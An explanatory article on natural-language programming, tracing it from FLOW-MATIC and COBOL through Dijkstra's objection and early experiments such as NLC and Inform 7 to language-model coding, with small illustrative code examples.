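# Natural-language programming with language models: what was promised and why source code remains

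## What it would mean to program in ordinary language

Natural-language programming means determining what a computer does by writing in an ordinary language such as English. People have hoped for it since the 1950s, and the hope now has a slogan inspired by language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2023, Andrej Karpathy, who had co-founded OpenAI and directed AI work at Tesla, posted, "The hottest new programming language is English." In his reply, *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, Gary Marcus counted almost four million views of the post, described programming in English as an old dream, and doubted that it is as good as claimed. TechRadar was still featuring the line in October 2026, in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy*.

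Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same promise to a wider public at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025. He announced a new programming language that "is called 'human'". He said that few people know C++ or Python but everybody knows human, and that the way to program a computer is to "just ask it nicely". In the CNBC report that Newsio (2025) reposted, his example was asking for a poem about the day's keynote and then telling the machine it could do better. Shibu (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned to Code*, took the speech to be about software and to mean that people who cannot program can now get an assistant to write code for them.

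A poem is not a program, though, and asking for code is different from doing without it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which presents a new language made of both prose and executable parts, calls Karpathy's line "as much fashion journalism as design intent". Scholarly definitions are also broad. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) define natural-language programming as any approach in which developers use everyday language to specify, modify or orchestrate software. This includes both systems that keep the English only briefly and systems in which the English is the entire program.

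### Source code and what surrounds it

A computer's processor carries out very small instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a value, or jumping to another instruction if a value is zero. Rather than writing these by hand, almost all programmers write source code, the text of a program in a language such as Python or Rust. A program called a compiler can translate source code into the processor's instructions before the code runs. The other common method is to use an interpreter, a program that carries out the source code step by step.

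Programming languages are formal languages, meaning that their rules determine which texts are valid and what each valid text means. A compiler applies these rules without guessing what the programmer meant. It rejects text that breaks a rule, but if the text is valid and wrong, the computer does the wrong thing exactly as written. The blog post *my prompt from 1997* (2026) says that lines of code generally correspond to operations the machine will perform, and that human languages such as English are impractical for describing anything that exactly.

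Source code is usually accompanied by two other kinds of text, a specification and tests. The specification, or spec, describes what the program must do, in prose, formal notation or both. It may be forty pages long or one line in an email. A test is code that runs the program on a case with a known right answer and reports any mismatch. Programmers collect tests into a test suite and run it after each change, because a fix in one place often breaks something in another.

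A language model is a program that computes which fragments of text are likely to follow a given text, and it produces whole answers by adding one fragment after another. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, including source code, so it often continues a request for a Python program with a working Python program. The instruction a person gives the model is called the prompt. The same prompt can produce different answers because the software around the model usually picks among the likely continuations with some randomness. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and responding to the results.

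### One sentence and the choices it leaves open

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes, "Email every customer who has not ordered in the last three months." Any employee would understand this, but writing a program to do it requires answering at least five questions that the owner did not address.

- Does "three months" mean three calendar months or 90 days? On 31 May, 90 days back is 2 March, while three calendar months back would be 31 February, which does not exist.
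- Does a cancelled order count as an order?
- Somebody who opened an account and never bought anything has, strictly speaking, not ordered in the last three months. Should they get the email?
- What about customers who have unsubscribed from the shop's emails?
- Whose time zone decides the date of an order? At half past eleven at night on 1 March in New York, it is already 2 March in London.

A few lines of Python settle all five:

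```python
shop_zone = ZoneInfo("Europe/London")
today = datetime.now(shop_zone).date()
cutoff = today - timedelta(days=90)

for customer in customers:
    if customer.unsubscribed:
        continue
    order_dates = [order.placed_at.astimezone(shop_zone).date()
                   for order in customer.orders
                   if not order.cancelled]
    if order_dates and max(order_dates) < cutoff:
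        send_email(customer, offer)
```

The program uses London time, the shop's time zone, for every date and sets the cutoff 90 days back. The word `continue` makes it skip anyone who has unsubscribed. For each remaining customer, it lists the dates of all orders that weren't cancelled and sends the email only if the list isn't empty and the latest date is before the cutoff. A customer who has never ordered therefore gets no email. The choice of time zone affects the New Yorker with the late-night order if the program runs on 31 May. In London time the order falls on the cutoff date, so the customer gets no email, but in New York time it falls a day earlier and the email would be sent.

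Two of the answers combine to produce a sixth case. A customer who placed one order and then cancelled it ends up with an empty list, so the program treats that person like someone who never ordered. Possibly nobody chose this behaviour, but it is in the program's text. A programmer who dislikes it can find the line responsible, change it, and check the change with a test that uses one invented customer.

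Leaving such details unsaid is usually called underspecification, and it is not always a fault. Sometimes any choice will do; the owner may not care about the difference between 90 days and three calendar months. Sometimes the speaker expects the listener to fill the gap, as with the unsubscribed customers, whom the law in many countries protects from such emails anyway. A short request takes little effort to write because it leaves out both kinds of detail. *Position* (2026), a paper that opposes fully replacing formal languages with natural ones, argues that prose can be shorter than formal code only when enough can be left unsaid.

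With any method of programming, someone or something makes these choices before the first email goes out. Methods differ in who or what makes them and in whether a written record of them remains.

### Four senses of the phrase

One way to program in English is to design a formal language that looks like English. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, is a famous example. A programmer using it might write `IF DAYS-SINCE-LAST-ORDER IS GREATER THAN 90 PERFORM SEND-EMAIL`. Somebody who has never programmed can read that line, but writing it requires knowing the language's exact rules, since a compiler that accepts `GREATER THAN` will reject `MORE THAN`. The programmer still has to make all five choices, although the English wording makes the program easier to read.

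In a request for code, the shop owner types the sentence to a language model, which writes something like the Python above. The owner or a programmer then keeps the Python. Most people who talk about programming in English today mean this. An article in Communications of the ACM, which also quotes a version of Karpathy's line, reports that developers can now build software "by simply asking AI to do it for them". The model has picked an answer to each of the five questions, perhaps without mentioning any of them, and anyone who can read the code can find the answers there. The original sentence may survive in a chat history, but editing it there doesn't change the program.

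In spec-as-source programming, the owner keeps a prose description as the source instead of code, and a model generates the code from it. When the shop's policy changes, the owner edits the description and has the model regenerate the code. Serious attempts at this date from late 2025. The model may handle details missing from the description differently each time it generates the code. If the description doesn't mention cancelled orders, for example, the model may count them in March and leave them out in June, even though nobody edited the description. The owner can add the rule to the description, which makes it longer, or add a test that fails whenever the generated code gets the rule wrong.

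The remaining possibility is prose that a model carries out directly, with no code written for the task. The owner gives the model the customer list, the sentence and access to the shop's email account, and the model works out who should get a message. Karpathy described this months before the slogan, in a November 2022 post that he keeps on his *fave tweets wall*. He called GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, a general-purpose computer that can "run natural language programs", with the prompt as the program. In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he compared three ways to sort texts by whether their tone is favourable. One can write some Python, train a neural network, or give a language model a prompt with a few examples in it. To change how the language model behaves, one rewrites the prompt.

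Instructions in ordinary language can be saved and reused. In *Skillware*, Fan and Lan (2026) study "skills", folders of written instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Their collection holds 138,133 distinct instruction files. They call the prose executable guidance, but add that it has neither the grammar nor the determinism of a formal programming language. Its effect depends on the model, the tools, the permissions and the current state of the task. They also deny that natural language is replacing code. A skill can include a script for any step that has to be exact, along with instructions for when to run it.

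Karpathy moves between these meanings. His 2022 post and 2025 talk concern prose that a model carries out. "Vibe coding", his February 2025 phrase for building software by talking to a model and judging the running result, concerns requests for code. A summary of his April 2026 talk, reposted by xskill, includes both meanings. It calls the text in front of the model "the new program" and describes the programmer's work as delegating large actions to agents, such as implementing a feature or writing tests and fixing the failures. Huang combines the two meanings in one sentence, treating writing a program and writing a poem as examples of the same thing.

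### Four questions to ask of any system

Advocates and critics use one phrase for all of this, so it helps to ask the same questions about each system. Who writes the text? Which text is the maintained artifact, the one people or agents keep and edit when the behaviour must change? What does the machine execute? Where do people find and repair errors?

| | Who writes | Maintained artifact | What the machine executes | Where people find and repair errors |
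|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-like formal language | Someone who has learned its rules | The English-like text | A translation of that text by fixed rules | Compiler messages and tests; repair in the text |
| Request for code | A person writes the request, a model the code | The code | The code | Reading, testing or using the program; repair in the code, often through another request |
| Spec-as-source | A person writes the spec, a model the code | The spec | The generated code | Tests and use; repair in the spec, then new code |
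| Prose carried out directly | A person, sometimes with a model's help | The prose, if anyone keeps it | The model, with the prose as its input | The results of each run; repair in the prose |

Whether a team programs in ordinary language depends mostly on which artifact it maintains. OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025) defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", a common definition taken from a widely used free-software licence. If a team prefers to change its software by editing an English description, and never touches the Python, then by this definition the description is the source code and the Python is closer to compiler output. If the team goes back to the Python whenever something breaks, the Python is still the source, however the first version was written. *my prompt from 1997* describes an example of the second case. The blogger gives the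 model the idea in English, and after the first attempt at an implementation spends a long time working with it on the details of the code.

When a model carries out instructions written in prose, keeping the text takes some discipline. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) recommends that each prompt have an owner, a change history and a place in version control, the system programmers use to record every edit so that they can undo it. One reason it gives is that a prompt in use can stop working properly without being edited, because the inputs, the model or the software around it has changed. Changes in inputs and surrounding software can cause problems for ordinary code too, but a new version of a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of a valid program, and there is no such rule for a new version of a language model.

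The scheme of Pimenova and colleagues adds some detail about errors. It sorts systems by whether the person makes one request or holds a conversation, whether the prose comes alone or with additions such as examples and tests, and whether anyone checks the result systematically or just looks at it. In vibe coding, the prose tends to come alone and the person tends to just look at the result. These distinctions help predict how likely the shop owner is to notice that the program has been writing to people who unsubscribed. They don't determine which text the owner should then change, so the question of which artifact is maintained has to be asked separately.

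Some systems don't fit into a single row of the table. A coding agent asked to send the shop's emails once may well write ten lines of Python, run them and delete them. This is not quite carrying out prose directly, because the machine runs code, but it also differs from an ordinary request for code because nobody keeps the result. If the owner saves the sentence and gives it to the agent again each quarter, the sentence is the maintained artifact, and the agent makes the five choices again each time.

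Whether anyone has kept the promise depends on what a person took it to mean. For someone who wanted a working program without learning Python, Huang's "human" may have needed to mean only a request for code. Someone who took Karpathy's line literally, with English replacing Python, is waiting for one of the arrangements in which people keep the prose and can leave the code alone.

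## English-like languages and Dijkstra's objection, 1955 to 1979

The first people to program in something like English used formal languages made of English words. Grace Hopper, who ran a programming department at the company that made UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, had to fight her own managers to build one. Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, recalled proposing in December 1953 that people write mathematical programs in mathematical notation and business programs in English statements, with a compiler for each. Mathematicians already shared a notation, so "SIN" meant the same thing in Berlin and Tokyo. People who handled payrolls and inventories had no shared notation, and few had mathematical training. Her group reviewed more than 500 business programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what those programs did.

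The managers replied that computers could not understand English words. Hopper answered that she never expected a computer to understand anything. The compiler would only check whether the bits that stored a word matched those of a verb on its list. By the end of January 1955 she had a preliminary definition of the language, and her group then built a trial compiler that took at most 20 statements. They replaced the English words in a sample program with French ones, then with German ones, and offered to run all three versions. But the managers thought it obvious that an American computer could not understand French or German, and the group spent four months assuring them that it would use only English.

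Because the words were so easy to swap, Hopper concluded that FLOW-MATIC, as the sales department named the language, was "never anything but a code". The compiler found the verb in each sentence and jumped to the routine for that verb. To make the jump quick, the designers chose verbs so that no two shared both their first and third letters. The compiler could tell DISPLAY from DIVIDE, for example, by the third letter. Every statement was a command, partly because German commands begin with a verb.

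Sperry Rand's *UNIVAC FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958), the manual for customers, offered the language to systems analysts, accountants and managers, who needed only to know the system they wanted and be able to describe it. In the manual's main example, a program matches a manufacturer's stock list (file A) with a price list (file B) by product number. One statement begins `COMPARE PRODUCT-NO (A) WITH PRODUCT-NO (B)` and includes the branch `IF EQUAL GO TO OPERATION 5`. Operation 5 copies the stock item to a new file and adds the price.

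An accountant could follow that, but writing it was harder. A file name could have at most twelve characters and no spaces, a field name needed its file's letter in parentheses, and operations had to be numbered consecutively from zero. Writing the English was also the last step, after a system design, a definition of the job and three successive charts. Sperry Rand told customers that every installation still required experienced career programmers, and that FLOW-MATIC could not protect an analyst from mistakes in logic.

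### A COBOL sentence taken apart

In May 1959 computer users and manufacturers met at the Pentagon and agreed to create a common business language for any make of computer. They wanted it in "an English notation and a narrative form", according to the National Bureau of Standards' *CODASYL COBOL Journal of Development 1968* (1969), an official account by the body in charge of the language. A committee had to combine the best of three existing languages, including FLOW-MATIC, and it had produced COBOL by December. HOPL, an online encyclopedia of programming languages, lists FLOW-MATIC's contributions as English-like names, a verb at the start of every statement, and the separation of data descriptions from procedures. Hopper's group also used FLOW-MATIC to write its first COBOL compiler.

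IBM's *Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL) General Information* (1961) introduces the language with a furniture maker's stock records. The firm has 50 salesmen's desks at $175 each, has just received 25 more and has shipped 15. The first sentence of the program is:

```cobol
ADD RECEIPTS TO STOCK-ON-HAND.
```

It reads as an instruction to a clerk, but each part has a fixed role.

- `ADD` is one of five arithmetic verbs, and COBOL fixes its meaning in advance. The programmer can't replace it with `INCLUDE` or `PUT`.
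- `RECEIPTS` is a name that the programmer chose. Another part of the program, the Data Division, has to describe it, including how many digits it has and where the decimal point goes. The compiler turns the name into a storage location. If that location holds letters by mistake, IBM warned, the computer may try to add them anyway.
- `TO` marks the item that will receive the result.
- The hyphens make `STOCK-ON-HAND` a single name. Without them the compiler would look for an item called `STOCK` and then meet two words it had no place for.
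- The period ends the sentence. This matters more after an `IF`, where everything up to the period depends on the condition.

The sentence changes the stock from 50 to 75, and a second sentence subtracts the shipments, leaving 60. The record still lists the value of the stock as $8,750, the figure for 50 desks, until another sentence multiplies the stock by the unit price and corrects the value to $10,500. A clerk would probably have updated the value without a separate order. IBM said more generally that a clerk does many things "by habit and instinct" that a computer needs explicit instructions to do.

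COBOL allows some variation in wording, but only within fixed rules. In `IS GREATER THAN`, the programmer may leave out `IS` and `THAN`, which are there only for readability, but may not misspell them. Shortened conditions can mislead a reader who relies on their English meaning. A person who reads `IF REGION NOT EQUAL TO "NORTH" OR "SOUTH"` will take it to exclude both regions. Present-day COBOL expands it to "region is not north, or region is not south", which is true of every region, since none is both. Ecma International, a standards body, wrote out COBOL's syntax in an extension of the notation that defines the grammar of ALGOL 60, a mathematical language that does not resemble prose.

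Participants at the 1959 meeting hoped that the language would help firms bring in relatively inexperienced programmers. Thoughtworks' *Is a codeless future an illusion?* (2026) recalls a more ambitious early argument, that business executives would write software in COBOL themselves. By 1968 the language's own committee had rejected that idea, writing in a report published by the National Bureau of Standards that "COBOL is a language for programmers" and not for people unfamiliar with computers. In his largely sympathetic *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), Shneiderman thought that the designers had expected managers at least to read the programs. He objected that the semantics of programming, what the statements do, is at least as hard as the syntax, but he credited COBOL with a readable style and with creating a large community of business programmers. John McCarthy,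 one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more critical, calling the result "like a tank controlled by reins and spurs" in *Programming a computer in English* (1990).

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has a similar history. Chamberlin and Boyce (1974), in *SEQUEL*, presented its first version, a "structured English query language" for data kept in tables. It used English keywords in fixed patterns and had the same power as first-order predicate calculus, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", but without its variables. They designed it for accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners who were willing to learn a query language. They thought natural language or menus would better suit people who used a computer too rarely to learn one.

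The shop owner from the previous section might use modern SQL to find customers with no order since the start of March:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers
WHERE NOT (last_order >= DATE '2026-03-02');
```

In English, a customer who has never ordered anything has not ordered since 2 March. But if the table leaves that customer's `last_order` empty, an SQL query that only compares `last_order` with that date omits the customer. This happens because SQL treats any comparison with an empty value as "unknown", keeps it unknown after `NOT`, and selects only rows whose condition is true, which the owner may not know.

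### The case for English in the 1960s

Some people who knew these languages well, including Jean Sammet, wanted to go much further. Sammet had been a key member of the committee that developed COBOL, as HOPL notes. In *The use of English as a programming language* (Sammet, 1966), she made a "personal plea" for programming in English or anyone else's natural language. She connected the subject with a programming language's users and what the language means to them.

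Hopper had also based her argument on users. History of Information's *UNIVAC II mainframe computer system* quotes her recalling businessmen who could have learned mathematical symbols but wouldn't, saying "I have not time to learn symbols". She invited anyone who preferred symbols to try teaching them to a vice-president or an admiral first, as she had done.

In *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming* (1966), Mark Halpern, who worked at a Lockheed research laboratory, attacked the assumption that formal notation was the obvious choice. He complained of "easy antitheses between natural sloppiness and formal precision" and found it far from clear that a notation modelled on mathematics would solve any pressing problem in practical programming. In the abstract of the 1967 reprint, he wrote that the supporters of natural language needed correcting about as often as its opponents.

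COBOL partly supports his view. It is exact, yet it uses almost no mathematical notation beyond a few arithmetic signs, which shows that a language can be precise without looking mathematical. But COBOL also weakens the case for English words. It replaces nearly all symbols with words and still requires a trained programmer, so the symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

Some people also doubted that programs should be written in ordinary English, as opposed to COBOL's version of it. The title of I. D. Hill's 1972 article in the Computer Bulletin begins "Wouldn't it be nice" and ends "or would it?" Ambiguity is a good reason for doubt. "Customers in London and Paris" means people in either city, while "customers with an account and an order" means people who have both. Readers can tell which meaning of "and" is intended because they know that people seldom live in two cities at once,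 and no computer program in the 1970s had more than a little of that kind of knowledge.

### Dijkstra's argument, step by step

The most famous attack on natural-language programming came at the end of the 1970s from Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who held that programmers should reason about programs as mathematicians reason about theorems. His short note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, starts from the common complaint that computers carry out instructions even when a moment's thought would show them to be mistaken. Programming languages had helped, because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer, but programmers still had to take care with a formal notation. Some people therefore proposed machines that would take instructions in our native languages, which would shift some of the burden from the person to the machine.

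Dijkstra objected that this treats the work as a fixed amount to be divided between person and machine. An interface, the boundary across which the two communicate, also creates work, and changing it can increase the work on both sides. Typing the shop owner's sentence takes ten seconds, but if it then takes an hour to discover how the machine interpreted "three months" and "ordered", that hour is also part of the work of using the sentence. Giving the machine a harder job therefore doesn't necessarily make the person's easier, though this doesn't prove that natural language takes more work in total.

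Dijkstra used the history of mathematics as evidence that the person might be worse off. He wrote that Greek mathematics "got stuck" because it remained verbal and pictorial, that algebra in the Muslim world died when it returned to prose, and that the "modern civilized world" could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols of people like Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole. This account is much too simple. Al-Khwarizmi solved quadratic equations in words in the ninth century, and Omar Khayyam solved cubic ones with geometry and prose around 1100.

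Still, Dijkstra's argument has some merit. One of al-Khwarizmi's problems asks for a square which, together with ten of its roots, makes thirty-nine. In symbols, that is x² + 10x = 39. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x + 5)² = 64, so the positive solution is x = 3. Dijkstra calls formal symbols a privilege because they let schoolchildren do what once took genius, and a schoolchild can solve this equation without understanding why the method works.

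Dijkstra argued that symbols have this power because a step in a formal text, to be legitimate, has to satisfy "only a few simple rules", and anyone can check whether it does. The rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He even defined the naturalness of our native tongues as the ease with which we make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

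Dijkstra conceded that a machine with a programming language is still "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions", but he could have admitted more plainly how much nonsense the language's rules allow. A COBOL compiler will reject `ADD RECEIPTS TO` because it has no destination, but accept a program that wrongly adds shipments to the stock and subtracts receipts.

Together, the premises support the modest conclusion that a machine that accepted our native tongue would have a much harder job and would not make our lives simpler. Dijkstra also made two claims that he presented as guesses. The first was that if natural language had been the only way to communicate with computers from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of working towards a usable formal system, perhaps for thousands of years. The second, which he called a "gut feeling", was that machines programmed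 in our native tongues would be as hard to make as to use.

People quote Dijkstra's last remark as if it were his argument, but neither depends on the other. Language models can write working software from a plain request, which ends any hope that machines programmed in natural language would be impossible to make. It doesn't show how hard they are to use well. The models also don't test his guess about computer science without formal languages, because they learned from an enormous stock of existing source code.

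### What changes when the machine can ask

Dijkstra wrote about machines that did exactly what they were told. The most direct challenge to that premise is a machine that can infer intentions and ask questions. Given the shop owner's sentence, it might leave out unsubscribed customers without being told to and ask whether a cancelled order counts. Such a machine is very close to the "more sensible machinery" whose advocates Dijkstra mocked.

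Dijkstra's premise about interfaces still holds, but its effect has to be measured. Asking and answering questions is also work at the interface. Answering five good questions may take the owner two minutes, far less time than learning Python. If the machine guesses without asking, it adds no work until a guess is wrong, and then somebody has to find out which one. Whether the total work goes up or down depends on how often the machine guesses right, whether it reveals its guesses, and how much harm a wrong one does. Dijkstra had no figures for any of this, and nobody in the 1970s could have had them.

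The historical premise is about what notation does for whoever is reasoning, so better machines don't refute it, but they do change who needs the notation. If the machine translates the owner's request into code and does all the reasoning about the code, the owner can benefit from the notation without ever reading it, much as a passenger benefits from an engineer's equations. This stops working when the owner has to judge whether the reasoning was right.

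The few simple rules are a property of the text, so they don't depend on the machine. A capable reader may notice problems that a compiler doesn't, such as an email about a "three-month absence" that is about to go to someone who joined last week. But that reader can also miss errors, whereas a compiler rejects every text that breaks its grammar. This is the strongest part of Dijkstra's case, and the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez has since used it to argue against keeping specifications in place of code.

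Inference has another limit, which he didn't mention. It can recover a preference that the owner has but didn't state, but not one she has never formed. If she has never thought about cancelled orders, there is no intention to infer, and either she or the machine must decide how to handle them. A 2026 theorem about how long a description has to be formalizes a closely related point.

The best reply to Dijkstra is that people have always instructed one another in prose, and it mostly works. Thoughtworks uses the example of asking a colleague for an online checkout that handles sales tax automatically. The request can be short because the colleague relies on background knowledge, asks which jurisdictions matter, and deals with odd cases along the way. On this view, Dijkstra should have compared formal text with prose interpreted by a competent listener, rather than with prose alone.

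That seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that a prose instruction can be useful without being complete. But it also depends on abilities that a competent office worker has and a program may lack. The employee working through the shop's customer list will probably stop and ask about the first strange case, such as a regular customer whose only recent order was cancelled. A program that misreads the same instruction can send ten thousand emails before anyone checks. An employee also tends to remember how a question was settled, so the owner gets the same policy the next time it comes up.

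When leaving something out would cause too much trouble, people stop relying on the listener to fill it in. They write contracts with defined terms or hand out forms. Hopper's group used forms in FLOW-MATIC. Programmers wrote the procedures as English sentences but described the data on preprinted forms with a space for each detail. Hopper much preferred the forms. She said that one of her major difficulties with free-form sentences was remembering the period at the end.

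## Experiments and narrow successes, 1980 to 2019

In *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980), Biermann and Ballard cited Dijkstra's note among the objections to natural-language programming and described a working system that they thought could meet some of them. One objection was that if a machine understands English imperfectly, people have to learn which English it accepts. Users discover the many gaps in such a system one at a time, whereas they can look up the short grammar of a programming language.

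The Natural Language Computer, or NLC, worked only on tables of numbers. The user typed a command, and NLC immediately carried it out on a table on the screen, marking every number it changed with an asterisk. If the wrong numbers changed, the user could type "Backup" to undo the command and try other words. To keep the English manageable, each sentence had to begin with an imperative verb and could mention only what was on the screen, such as rows, columns and entries. A shop owner who wanted to email lapsed customers would first have had to turn customers and orders into rows and numbers, which is already part of programming.

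For the command "Add y to the zero entries", NLC looked up each word in a dictionary of about 300 words. "Zero" could be a verb, an adjective or a number, so the program searched for a combination of meanings that made a grammatical and sensible command. It then identified the entries the phrase referred to and added y to them. Users could also define new verbs. One example begins "Define a way to sumcolrow testmat into ans" and continues with two ordinary commands that total the columns and rows of a sample table. After "End the definition", the user could use "sumcolrow" as a command on any other table of a suitable size.

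NLC accepted at least 55 ways of saying "Double the first row in matrix 1", including "Divide row 1 by 0.5", but it rejected "Please double row 1". It could handle "Double each entry in the first column" but not "Double the first entry in each column", because the second command requires finding a different first entry for every column. Few users would have guessed that the second command was harder.

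In April 1979 the Duke University team paid 23 students from a first programming course to try the system, NLC. Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon published the study in 1983 as *An Experimental Study of Natural Language Programming*. Each student worked alone, typically spending 35 minutes on a tutorial, 15 on exercises and 50 on a problem like those in a first programming course. While solving the problems, the students typed 1,581 sentences, and NLC processed 81 percent of them correctly at the first attempt. It rejected the others, about half because of its own limitations and half because of the students' mistakes.

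That comes to about 69 sentences and 13 rejections per student, or one rejection every four minutes. The students tolerated this, and Biermann, Rodman and colleagues reported in *Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving* that the students were quite satisfied. A rejection also does fairly little harm, since the user sees it immediately and no numbers change. But all 23 students were already learning to program, so their results are weak evidence about people who never have.

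The students also attempted the same problems in PL/C, the language of their course. The 1980 article gives no results for that half of the test and refers readers to a technical report. The 81 percent figure measures how much of the students' English NLC could process, so it doesn't show that English was a better choice than PL/C.

*Learning and comprehension of BASIC and natural language computer programming by novices* compared the two approaches with 70 people who had never programmed. For five sessions, 24 solved problems in BASIC and 23 solved corresponding problems in natural language. The other 23 began in natural language and switched to BASIC after three sessions. What they had learned in natural language transferred completely to BASIC. This suggests that much of what a beginner has to learn is the same in both, and that learning the notation is the smaller part.

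### What people leave out

NLC responded to every sentence its users wrote. At IBM, Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, studied what people write when nobody has told them what form to use. He asked 14 college students with no computer experience to imagine they were clerks in a personnel office and write instructions for a new colleague. The instructions covered six tasks using three files of employee records. The first task was to list every photographer rated "superior". The students told him that the tasks were straightforward and needed little explanation.

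Miller counted the necessary actions that the students' instructions omitted. The 14 students together made one omission in each of the first two tasks, but 54 in the fourth. The fourth task asked for technicians earning at least $6 an hour, together with unmarried employees earning less than that, and it required all three files. Two files were sorted by name and the third by employee number, so a clerk who had only a name needed to look up the number first, a step the students often left out. In an easier task, calculating wages, some never said to multiply the hours by the hourly rate.

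The students also left out almost everything that programmers write to control the order of the work. Nobody described the data in advance or wrote an "else", the part of a program that covers what to do when a condition is false. Miller read two lines from one student's instructions to about two dozen people with no programming training: see if the person's age is greater than 50, and write his name on a list. When the person was 40, almost all of them said that "of course" you go on to the next one. They knew this from what one always does in that kind of situation, since it wasn't in the instructions.

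Another difficulty was that, in 42 percent of the students' references to data, the reader needed information from outside the current step to tell which records or list the student meant. The students also ordered their instructions differently from a program. Miller gave the example of packing Christmas decorations. A program puts the packing step inside several layers of loops and conditions, while plain instructions begin with packing the large red ones twelve to a box and add only at the end that the decorations should be unbroken.

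Miller concluded that the three major obstacles to programming in natural language were style, the dependence of meaning on context, and knowledge of the world. Vocabulary was less of a problem than he had feared, since the students used only 610 different words in 84 sets of instructions. His evidence is limited because the students were writing for a clerk, who would not need to be told about the person of 40, so many of their omissions showed good judgement about the reader. The missing steps in the fourth task are harder to excuse. Miller couldn't tell whether the students knew those steps and failed to write them down or had never worked them out.

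A much later experiment bears on that doubt. *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025) had people describe small calculations, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, to another person or a language model, and used test cases to check whether the description was understood. People who could program did better, though not overwhelmingly. Asking the writer for worked examples often helped, while letting the reader ask for clarification helped less. This is a reason not to expect too much from a machine that can ask questions, at least if it asks the wrong ones.

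### A small set of meanings

A program can handle many of these gaps if the writer could mean only a few things. Around 1970, the program SHRDLU followed English commands about toy blocks, and LUNAR turned geologists' questions about Apollo moon rocks into database queries. Pimenova and colleagues call this grounding, which means connecting language to operations that a machine can execute within a well-defined domain. Most of the later successes also relied on it.

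Inform 7 is a language for writing interactive fiction, games in which the player reads a description and types commands such as OPEN OVEN. Graham Nelson released it in April 2006, when Montfort (2006), in *Announcing*, described its code as looking like English prose. A small game might begin like this:

```inform7
The Bakery is a room. "Loaves cool on wire racks."
The Yard is north of the Bakery.
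The oven is a closed openable container in the Bakery.
The cloth is in the Yard.
```

Instead of opening the oven when the player is not carrying the cloth:
    say "The handle is too hot to touch."
```

The compiler already has definitions of rooms, containers, directions and actions. From the second sentence it infers that the Yard is a room, and it adds the way back south, which the author didn't mention. The third sentence creates an object and gives it two properties from a built-in list. The last sentence attaches a rule to the built-in action of opening. When a player types OPEN OVEN, the game looks for rules about that action, checks whether the player has the cloth, and prints the message if not. Montfort noted that Inform 7 still produced z-code, a format that existing game-playing programs could run.

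If the author instead writes "The player needs the cloth to open the oven", the compiler rejects the sentence because nothing has defined "needs". *Programming in Inform 7* (2019) describes how easy it is to forget that Inform 7 is a programming language, type what one wants in plain English, and get an error. The *Inform 7 Programmer's Manual* calls the language "easy to read but hard to write", because it fails to recognize many phrasings that it "ought" to. COBOL's users had the same experience. Still, IFWiki's *Inform 7* lists 916 games written with it, and Nelson (2020) said in *Narrascope 2020 talk* that writers and educators used it widely. Interactive fiction suits this approach because its authors have to write English descriptions anyway, and most of the program consists of facts about places and things.

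AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling other programs on its computers, was less successful. A user can write `tell application "Finder" to empty trash`, and each program supplies a dictionary of the objects and commands it accepts. Apple also made French and Japanese versions, as Hopper's group had done when it replaced FLOW-MATIC's English words with French ones. William Cook, who helped design AppleScript, later judged that allowing so many wordings had confused programmers more than it had helped them.

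Hugo Liu and Henry Lieberman's Metafor (2005) turned a user's story into only an outline of a Python program, so it could avoid the strictness of a compiler. Given a sentence about a bartender who makes drinks, it would create an object for the bartender with an action for making drinks. A person still had to write the working program. Mihalcea, Liu and Lieberman (2006) then mapped English descriptions of steps and loops onto program structures, using programming assignments collected from the web. They called earlier work such as NLC rather ambitious for trying to produce complete programs.

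NLyze, an Excel add-in that Sumit Gulwani and Mark Marron presented in 2014, produced complete but very small programs. They first designed a formal language for common spreadsheet tasks, such as selecting rows, totalling columns and formatting cells. If a sheet has columns for customer, city and amount, and the user types "add up the amounts for London", the likely meaning is the sum of the amounts in rows whose city is London, because "amounts" resembles a column name and "London" appears in the city column. NLyze ranked the possible programs and restated them in structured English so that the user could check them.

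Gulwani and Marron collected 3,570 English descriptions of 40 tasks. NLyze ranked the intended program first for 94 percent of the descriptions and among the top three for 97 percent. The method works because there are few candidate programs. A sheet with ten columns and five ways to summarize each allows only 50 simple summaries, and the words on the sheet rule out most of them. The method would be of little use for the shop owner's request, because nothing on a spreadsheet determines whether a cancelled order counts.

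Stephen Wolfram had made a broader claim in November 2010, in a blog post titled *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*. His company had just added English input to Mathematica, its software for mathematics. A user could type an equals sign and a phrase such as "plot sine of x from 0 to 10", and the software would return the formal command `Plot[Sin[x], {x, 0, 10}]` along with the graph. Mathematica already had thousands of functions, many of which did a great deal in a single command, so the software could often match a short phrase to one of them. The claim was right about short requests, but the feature could not turn a page of English into a whole program, and users still had to put longer programs together in Mathematica's own language.

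People can adapt to a system's limits without studying them. *Natural Language as an Interface Style* (Long, 1994) reviewed experiments in which a hidden person played the computer and users came to copy its short replies and vocabulary. It also reported a 1989 comparison by Napier and colleagues in which more people solved business problems on a spreadsheet with restricted English than with menus, and the advantage grew with practice. Long held that a real natural-language interface is one whose users never have to learn its grammar explicitly. The spreadsheet system may have met that standard, but Inform 7 doesn't, because its users have to learn its grammar from a manual.

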